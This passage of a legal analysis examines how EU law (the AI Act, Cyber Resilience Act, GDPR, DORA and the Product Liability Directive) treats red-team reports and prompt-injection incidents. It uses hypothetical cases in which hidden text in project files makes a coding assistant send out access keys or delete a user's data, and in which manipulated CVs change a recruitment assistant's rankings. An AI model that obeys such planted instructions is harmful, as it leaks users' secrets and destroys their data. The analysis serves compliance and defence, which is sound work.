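A red-team finding doesn't normally start the 24-hour deadline, because a vulnerability is "actively exploited" only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. The Commission's FAQs give the example of a testing laboratory that finds an unpatched flaw on the manufacturer's behalf. The manufacturer doesn't have to report the flaw if nothing suggests that an attacker used it earlier. According to SCHUTZWERK, the BSI, Germany's cybersecurity agency, doesn't treat a vulnerability with published attack code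 as actively exploited until someone observes an attack that uses the code.

Suppose the company's testers find that a file in a project can make the coding assistant send out access keys, the secret codes that programs use to log in to other services. The company must fix the flaw but needn't report it. It should also search its logs, because it would have to report the flaw if it found evidence that someone had already exploited it. This gives companies an incentive to keep poor logs. The FAQs state that the reporting duty doesn't itself require monitoring, so a company with poor logs will rarely learn anything that it has to report. An authority could still object to the poor logs as a weakness in the product's security.

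Manufacturers may voluntarily report other vulnerabilities to a CSIRT or to ENISA, according to the European Parliament's *Cyber Resilience Act* summary, though the platform doesn't accept voluntary reports yet. A voluntary report would be worth making if the same hidden instruction worked on several vendors' coding assistants, since a CSIRT could contact them all more easily than one small vendor could.

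### A prompt injection seen in the wild

The legal categories fit ordinary bugs better than prompt injection. Suppose the incident of 16 November began when a programmer at an insurance company opened a public code project. The project's instructions file contained a hidden prompt for coding assistants to send any access keys they found to an outside server, and the small company's assistant did so.

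Arguing that it built the assistant to follow instructions would help the company no more here than under the AI Act. The Cyber Resilience Act defines a vulnerability as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit, and a tendency to obey strangers' text is at least a susceptibility. Blaming the large developer's model would not help either. Addleshaw Goddard explains that a manufacturer has to report a flaw from a third-party component if attackers have exploited it in the manufacturer's own product, which is what happened here. The large developer may not have to report anything under this Act if it supplies the model only as an online service.

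If the assistant ignores the same text every time, the attempt has failed and nobody has exploited anything, even if the text appears in a thousand public projects. The company would still have good reason to add the text to its tests.

Deciding what counts as one vulnerability is harder. If the company reports in November that its assistant can obey text in project files, does it have to report again in January when a different wording works? Reporting every new wording would swamp the CSIRTs. But if one report covered all future injections, the authorities might never hear about a later attack that deletes code instead of stealing keys. A sensible compromise is to define the vulnerability by its attack path and the damage it allows, as a well-written finding does. The company would then file a new report when attackers reach something new or get past the measure described in the last report.

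Some of this uncertainty may not matter under the rule on severe incidents. An incident is severe if it harms, or could harm, the product's ability to protect sensitive data or functions, as when an assistant gives away access keys. It is also severe if it has led, or could lead, to malicious code running in the product or on the user's systems, as when an assistant runs an attacker's program. The BSI warns that an attack on a customer isn't automatically a severe incident, because it may be unable to affect the product's security. Here, though, the attack worked through the product.

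A successful, malicious prompt injection in an installed product is probably reportable, though only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle the question. Until it does, sending a short early warning is much less burdensome than defending a decision not to report.

### The same evidence under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies whenever a tool processes personal data, whether people install it or open it in a browser. The GDPR distinguishes the controller, who decides why and how to use the data, from the processor, who handles the data on the controller's behalf. For the recruitment assistant, the employer is normally the controller and the small company is the processor.

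Article 32 requires both to protect the data with measures that suit the risk. Where appropriate, these include a process for regularly testing how well the measures work. The October test of the recruitment assistant, the November retest and the monthly attacks would together be good evidence of such a process, whereas a single audit from two years ago would not. Unlike the guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, Article 32 expressly takes the cost of a measure into account. The company could therefore reasonably argue under the GDPR that a fix is too expensive, but still fail to meet the Act's requirements if the remaining risk is too high.

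Under Article 35, the controller must carry out an impact assessment before it starts any processing that is likely to create a high risk for people. Using software to rank job applicants very probably creates such a risk. The employer has to describe the processing, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and the measures against them. It needs the small company's results to set out the risks and measures properly. The assessment should include the figure of 6 manipulated CVs in 200, along with the employer's own precautions, such as having a recruiter read the CVs just below the cut-off. If a high risk would remain despite the measures, the employer must consult the data protection authority before it starts the processing. It also has to review the assessment when the risk changes, so it needs to hear about a new model or a serious new finding.

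Under Article 33, the controller must notify the authority of a personal data breach without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. A processor must tell the controller without undue delay. The October test leaked only the salaries of invented applicants, so it wasn't a personal data breach. If the testers had reached a real applicant's file without authorisation, it could have been one, even though they meant no harm.

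An attack on the coding assistant can trigger reporting duties under both laws. Suppose the stolen files also included a test database with the names, addresses and claims of 300 real policyholders. The small company reports the attack to the CSIRT and tells the insurer, which then has to notify its data protection authority and, if the risk to them is high, the policyholders. The two 72-hour periods may start at different times because the companies may become aware at different times. Addleshaw Goddard advises companies to align their procedures so that one event doesn't produce inconsistent reports. The Commission has made this easier by basing its test for awareness under the Cyber Resilience Act on the existing guidelines for GDPR breaches.

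Regulators have begun to apply these rules to language models. In December 2024 Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million, partly for not notifying it of a leak in March 2023. A bug had let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations and had exposed some subscribers' payment details. OpenAI contested the fine in court, so the decision reflects one regulator's view more than settled law. The bug was in an ordinary software library, so testing with hostile prompts might not have found it.

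The same month, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, issued an opinion on AI models trained on personal data. Under the opinion, such a model is anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data about the people in its training data, or of obtaining that data through queries, is insignificant. The Board wants authorities to consider how the developer tested the model's resistance to extraction attacks. A large developer that claims its model is anonymous therefore needs red-team results to support the claim.

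The breach rules may soon change. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) summarises the position EU member states agreed in October 2026. Controllers would have to notify the authority only of breaches likely to create a high risk, and would have 96 hours to do so. Each country would also set up one entry point for reports of cyber and data incidents under several EU laws, instead of the single EU-level one the Commission had proposed. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reported that negotiations would begin once the European Parliament had agreed its own position. Until a new law applies, the current 72-hour deadline and lower risk threshold remain in force.

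### Threat-led tests of financial firms

The Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, sets a stricter testing duty for some banks, insurers and other financial firms. Those selected by their supervisors must undergo threat-led penetration testing, normally at least every three years. Testers study the attackers most likely to target the firm and imitate them against live systems that support its critical functions. The firm then sends the authority a summary of the findings and its plans to fix them. If the test covers an outside supplier's service, the firm must make sure that the supplier takes part. Before selling the coding assistant to a bank, the small company should therefore check whether its contract with the large developer allows such a test.

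## How authorities obtain these documents and what they may infer

A bank must send its supervisor a summary of each threat-led test. Most other test reports on AI tools stay with the company until an authority asks for them. National authorities can ask about systems such as the recruitment assistant. The AI Office can ask about the models inside them and, since August 2026, about some systems.

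### What a national authority can demand

Article 21 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to give an authority, on reasoned request, all the documents needed to demonstrate conformity. The duty also covers the system's automatic logs, as far as the provider controls them (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 21 AI Act Cooperation with competent authorities*). For recruitment tools, it applies from 2 December 2027, along with the other high-risk rules.

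Article 74 has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 74* page. The article gives market surveillance authorities full access to the documentation and to the data used for training, validation and testing. They get the source code only if they need it to assess conformity, and only if checks based on the documents and data haven't been enough.

For sixteen months, authorities can demand documents that the high-risk rules don't yet require anyone to write. If an authority asked the small company for its file this week, the company could probably reply that it doesn't have to demonstrate conformity yet. But if it has test reports, it would risk a separate fine by denying that they exist, because giving a false answer can itself be penalised.

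A request may well start with a complaint. Article 85 lets anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement complain to the authority, so a rejected applicant could attach the public report and point to the sentence about 6 manipulated CVs in 200. An employee who knows of an unpublished finding can report it under the EU's whistleblower rules, which Article 87 extends to the AI Act.

If the authority has sufficient reason to think that the assistant endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must evaluate the assistant against all the Act's requirements. If it finds a breach, the company has at most 15 working days to correct, withdraw or recall the product, according to Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act. The repair of RA-2026-07, the leak of salary histories, took 18 working days. The company could have met the deadline by switching off automatic acknowledgements, but not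 by waiting for version 3.2. Under Article 82, the authority can also require measures against a high-risk system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk.

Other bodies can get the file through the market surveillance authority. An equality body that suspects discrimination against older applicants can request any documents it needs for its work, and the authority must obtain them from the company if necessary. If the documents don't show whether discrimination occurred, the equality body can ask the authority to organise a technical test. The company wouldn't choose the testers or agree the scope with them.

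An authority may see evidence that the small company never saw. If the authority can't finish its investigation because it lacks information about the model, it can ask the AI Office, which must supply within 30 days whatever information the Office considers relevant.

### The systems that moved to the AI Office

The Digital Omnibus, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gave the AI Office sole responsibility for AI systems whose provider, or another company in the same corporate group, also developed the model. It did the same for AI systems that are, or form part of, a very large online platform or search engine. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence* gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date.

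| Tool | Supervisor |
|---|---|
| The small company's recruitment assistant, on the large developer's model | National authority |
| A recruitment assistant that the large developer builds on its own model | AI Office |
| A ranking tool built into a very large online platform | AI Office |
| The large developer's own AI system for a medical device or a power grid | National authority |

The exceptions in the last row also include systems for the administration of justice and some systems from police forces, border authorities and financial institutions. Employers stay under national supervision unless they belong to the developer's group. If the large developer bought the small company, the AI Office would take over supervising the assistant's provider, even though the product had not changed.

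For these systems, the AI Office can send a simple request or a formal decision. A company may decline a simple request, but any answer it gives must be correct and not misleading. The Office can also order a company to keep documents, enter its business premises, copy its records, question its staff and seal rooms. It can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover on a company that resists.

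The AI Office may use the information it collects only for the purposes of the AI Act. A recital adds that authorities may reuse information between the AI Act and the Digital Services Act only if the company agrees.

### How the Commission examines a model

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models increase in three steps. Article 91 lets the Commission, acting through the AI Office, request the provider's documentation and further information it needs to assess compliance. Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself, either because that information is insufficient or to investigate systemic risks. Article 93 lets it require the provider to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These articles don't include a power to search premises, so the Commission depends more on what the provider hands over.

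The AI Office sent its first requests for information in August 2026. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, notes that the Commission has promised signatories of the Code more trust, while other providers can expect more requests and more detailed questions. Christoph also describes the unit responsible for the most capable models as small, and cites a recommendation to increase the staff supervising general-purpose models to at least 160 by 2030. With so few staff, the unit has to choose where to look first, and a developer's public reports are an obvious place to start.

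*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how evaluations and proceedings work. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The European Commission can demand every level of access that the provider's own employees have, including access to source code, the weights and the servers that host the model. The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, and the provider must not hamper it with technical restrictions. This can amount to white-box access, which developers voluntarily give to few outside testers.

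The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging of the evaluators' activity, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. A provider that could read the evaluators' prompts might guess what they suspected, or train its next model on their tests. But logs help a provider notice theft, and without them it will have no record of its own if the two sides later disagree about a result. The Commission could sensibly compromise by keeping the log and showing the provider the relevant parts later, though the regulation doesn't require this.

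If the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider, and whether they have had contracts with any provider during at least the previous 12 months. The regulation doesn't automatically exclude experts with such contracts. Doing so could rule out many of the people who know these models best, such as the evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI. A provider can object to an expert if it gives reasons, and the Commission can end the appointment if serious doubts arise about the expert's independence.

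In urgent cases, the Commission can act before it opens formal proceedings. It can order interim measures and even keep a model off the market if an infringement seems likely at first sight and there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. A published universal jailbreak could lead to such an order against the large developer if the case for release depended on the safeguards.

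The Commission can reopen a case it has closed if it relied on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information, if the provider breaks its binding commitments, or if the systemic risks change significantly. It normally has five years to impose a fine. Each request for information restarts that period, up to a total of ten years, so a Model Report from 2026 could still be relevant in 2036. Court proceedings can extend the period further.

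### Fines and confidentiality

| Subject | Maximum fine for breaching the provider's duties | Maximum fine for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk system | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover | €7.5 million or 1% |
| General-purpose model | €15 million or 3% | €15 million or 3% |

The maximum fine is normally the higher of the two amounts. For AI systems, it is the lower amount if the company is small or medium-sized or a small mid-cap. A small company with an annual turnover of €3 million therefore risks at most €90,000 for a breach and €30,000 for misleading an authority. An order to withdraw its main product would probably harm it more than either fine. A large developer with a turnover of €20 billion risks up to €600 million for either offence.

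The row on models follows the European Commission's *Article 101* page, which lists intent or negligence as a condition for fines. Christoph gives a 1% limit on fines for failing to supply information about a model, but the official text has no separate, lower limit for those failures.

The fines for incorrect information about a system apply to answers that a company gives to an authority or a notified body, so a misleading public report doesn't trigger them by itself. But a company that answers a request by sending that report as though it were complete may well have misled the authority.

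Article 78 requires authorities to protect trade secrets, including source code, to request only data they strictly need, and to delete it once they no longer need it. A provider accused of an infringement involving a model can see the evidence, but mostly through outside lawyers and technical experts who must keep it confidential. Anyone who voluntarily gives documents to the Commission agrees to such access. An independent researcher who submits a jailbreak report should therefore mark the confidential passages. If the researcher ignores the Commission's request to identify secrets, the Commission can treat the information as non-confidential.

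### Five readings of a published report

The provisions in this part are law, but applying them to a voluntary red-team report requires interpretation, and an authority or court could reject any of the five readings. The court decisions concern data protection law, so they support the readings only by analogy.

| Reading | Wording that invites it | Wording that avoids or weakens it |
|---|---|---|
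| Proof of diligence | "Testers found a leak in version 3.1. After the fix, they found none in 300 attempts" | "Our assistant undergoes rigorous testing" |
| Proof that a risk was known | "We know that text in a CV can change the ranking" | "6 of 200 manipulated CVs rose by at least five places. We accepted this risk on 27 November for these reasons" |
| Benchmark for later conduct | "We test every month and never release above 5%" | "In 2026 we tested monthly with a limit of 5%. We will explain any change" |
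| Promise to customers | "Protects applicants' data from prompt injection" | "Version 3.2 leaked no data in 300 attempts with default settings" |
| Sign of omission | "The full results of our security tests" | "This summary leaves out attack wordings and source code, but no finding rated High" |

A company will hope that the authority reads these documents as evidence of diligence. Article 99(7) supports this reading because it requires authorities to consider a company's technical and organisational measures, its cooperation and whether it reported the infringement itself. For models, Article 101 requires the Commission to take into account commitments made under the Code. The Court of Justice of the EU dealt with a similar question in *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023), after hackers stole data from Bulgaria's tax agency. It held that a successful attack doesn't by itself prove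 that security was inadequate, but that the organisation must prove its measures were appropriate. A dated record of a test, the fix and a retest helps prove this.

The factors in Article 99 affect whether an authority imposes a fine and how large it is, but they don't make a breach lawful. Publishing a report doesn't count as notifying the authority, so a company that wants credit for reporting a flaw should send the authority a letter.

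The same dates can prove that the company knew of a risk. That knowledge matters for the duty to act under Article 20 and for Article 99(7), which distinguishes intentional from negligent infringements. An authority can use the advisory on RA-2026-07 to count the days between discovery and repair, and ask on which of those days the company told employers to switch off acknowledgements. In *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), the Court of Justice held that data protection authorities can fine an organisation that could not have been unaware that its conduct was unlawful, whether or not it realised that it was breaking the rules.

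The company can answer that knowing about a weakness isn't the same as knowing about a breach. The Act accepts some residual risk, and every developer knows that models sometimes obey hidden instructions. This argument is stronger for the ranking flaw than for the missing permission check, which had an obvious fix. An honest report will still show that the company knew about the weaknesses, but the company can state alongside them what it did and when.

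An authority might also judge the company's later conduct against the report. Article 9 requires tests against limits set in advance, and the company has published its own limit. If it stops the monthly tests in 2027, or raises the limit to 10% just after a result of 8%, the authority can ask why. A voluntary target isn't a binding commitment, and the company could fairly object that the law sets the minimum and that punishing those who once exceeded it would discourage ambition. But the earlier practice is good evidence that monthly tests were feasible, and Article 9 requires design measures as far as they are technically feasible. Rivals may face the same argument once several vendors publish such tests.

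Customers may read the report as a promise. The Act defines a system's intended purpose partly by the provider's promotional and sales materials. If the company claims on its sales page that the assistant is safe for automatic rejections, that use becomes part of the intended purpose, and the company has to assess its risks even though the October testers never tried it. When consumers buy digital services, the quality they can expect under EU contract law also depends partly on the trader's public statements. Employers are businesses, so the quality they can expect depends more on the contract and national law. The company's best defence is that a test result describes past attempts, so "no leaks in 300 attempts" stays true even if a later attempt succeeds.

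An authority can draw the most damaging inferences when it has both the public and the internal version of a report. It can obtain the internal version under Article 74, and the fines for misleading answers discourage the company from cleaning up that version first. If the public report mentions one High finding and the internal report contains four, the authority will want to know who removed the other three. Anthropic's public and private accounts of how much AI had sped up its research differ more subtly, since both can be true and still leave different impressions.

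A difference between the versions doesn't prove deception, since the Act protects business secrets and some details would help attackers. The company can defend its cuts much more easily if it keeps a list of every passage it removed, with the reason and the name of the person who decided.

### Product liability

The AI Act provides for fines but doesn't let people claim compensation. People harmed by software can use other laws, including the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, which makes manufacturers liable for defective products even if they weren't careless. The directive works through national laws and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Older products remain under the 1985 directive.

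Under the new directive, software is a product even if people use it through a browser. The recruitment assistant is therefore within the directive's scope, although it's outside the Cyber Resilience Act. Version 3.2 came out a month too early for the new rules to apply, but a substantial modification after 9 December could bring the assistant under them.

Most people the assistant is likely to harm still couldn't claim under the directive. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that the victim doesn't use professionally. Purely financial loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination aren't grounds for a claim by themselves. An applicant whose salary history leaked would sue under the GDPR instead.

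The coding assistant is a better example. Suppose the small company releases a new version in January 2027, and a hobby programmer uses it to open a public project. One of the project's files contains a hidden instruction to delete everything the assistant can reach, and the assistant deletes 11 years of family photos. Restoring part of the collection costs €1,800.

To get the company's internal documents, the programmer has to present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. A public report on hidden instructions in project files would help a great deal. The court can then order the company to disclose relevant evidence it holds, as far as is necessary and proportionate, but the court must protect trade secrets. The company couldn't refuse to hand over a test report just because it had marked it "confidential".

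The programmer normally has to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them. But the court presumes that the product was defective in any of three situations:

- the company fails to disclose the evidence that the court ordered;
- the product breached mandatory safety requirements meant to protect against this kind of damage;
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use.

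The court can also presume a defect, a causal link or both if the programmer shows that they are likely and technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove. The company can rebut each presumption, but it would have little evidence for this without logs or test reports.

Courts must consider safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements when judging whether a product is defective. For the coding assistant, the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements are the most likely to apply, though the Act's main duties don't start until December 2027. A hacker's involvement doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim if a defect also contributed to the damage. That liability can be reduced if the victim carelessly failed to install an update, so the company has a good reason to publish a clear advisory.

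In *Boston Scientific* (2015), the Court of Justice decided a case that began with a manufacturer's own warning. The manufacturer had found through its quality control that a component in some pacemakers might fail, and it advised doctors to consider replacing the pacemakers. The court held that all devices in such a series could count as defective, without proof that a particular one was faulty. The decision concerned the old directive and devices on which patients' lives depended. A court might well expect less of a coding assistant, but the comparison is plausible because every copy of a program contains the same code.

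The new directive also protects manufacturers that repair their products. A product isn't defective merely because a better version appears later. According to a recital, a recall or similar step by the manufacturer doesn't by itself create a presumption of defectiveness. A manufacturer can therefore release a safer version without conceding that the old one was defective, although the test report behind the update may still prove that it was.

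### Is silence safer?

Publishing nothing is a reasonable strategy for a company that considers only the next lawsuit. A public report gives claimants their first piece of evidence without any effort on their part, shows when the company knew of a flaw, and contains statements they can quote in court. Many small vendors will also never face an investigation.

The argument is mistaken because a company can know about a problem without publishing it, and the law already requires companies to record much of this knowledge. Providers of high-risk systems must keep signed test reports, signatories of the Code send their results to the AI Office, and makers of installed software will have to document their cybersecurity risks. A company that published nothing would still have the same 12 leaked e-mails in its file, and the applicant's lawyer would find them later, together with evidence that the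 company had told nobody.

Testing the recruitment assistant less, to avoid learning about its flaws, would breach Article 9 once the high-risk rules apply. It wouldn't help the vendor much in court either. Product liability law has a defence for undiscoverable defects, but it depends on the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge, not on what the manufacturer chose to find out. Research on prompt injection has been published for years, so a vendor would struggle to argue that the danger was undiscoverable.

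Having lawyers commission the tests is unlikely to extend legal privilege to test reports that the AI Act requires in the technical documentation. An outside lawyer's advice on the findings may be privileged, but in *Akzo Nobel* (2010), a competition case, the Court of Justice refused to extend privilege to communications with in-house lawyers. The company should keep the legal advice and the test results in separate documents.

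From December 2027, the company will also have to warn employers, and sometimes the authority, about certain dangers, so staying silent can in itself be unlawful. The company can still decline to publish a report on its website, because these duties don't require it to.

The case for not publishing is strongest when the law requires neither testing nor a warning, as with a browser tool that turns recipes into shopping lists and stores nothing about its users. Publishing a report on that tool would create evidence that might otherwise never exist. For the recruitment assistant, the evidence exists anyway, and a public summary adds little legal risk if it matches the file and gives employers time to protect their applicants.
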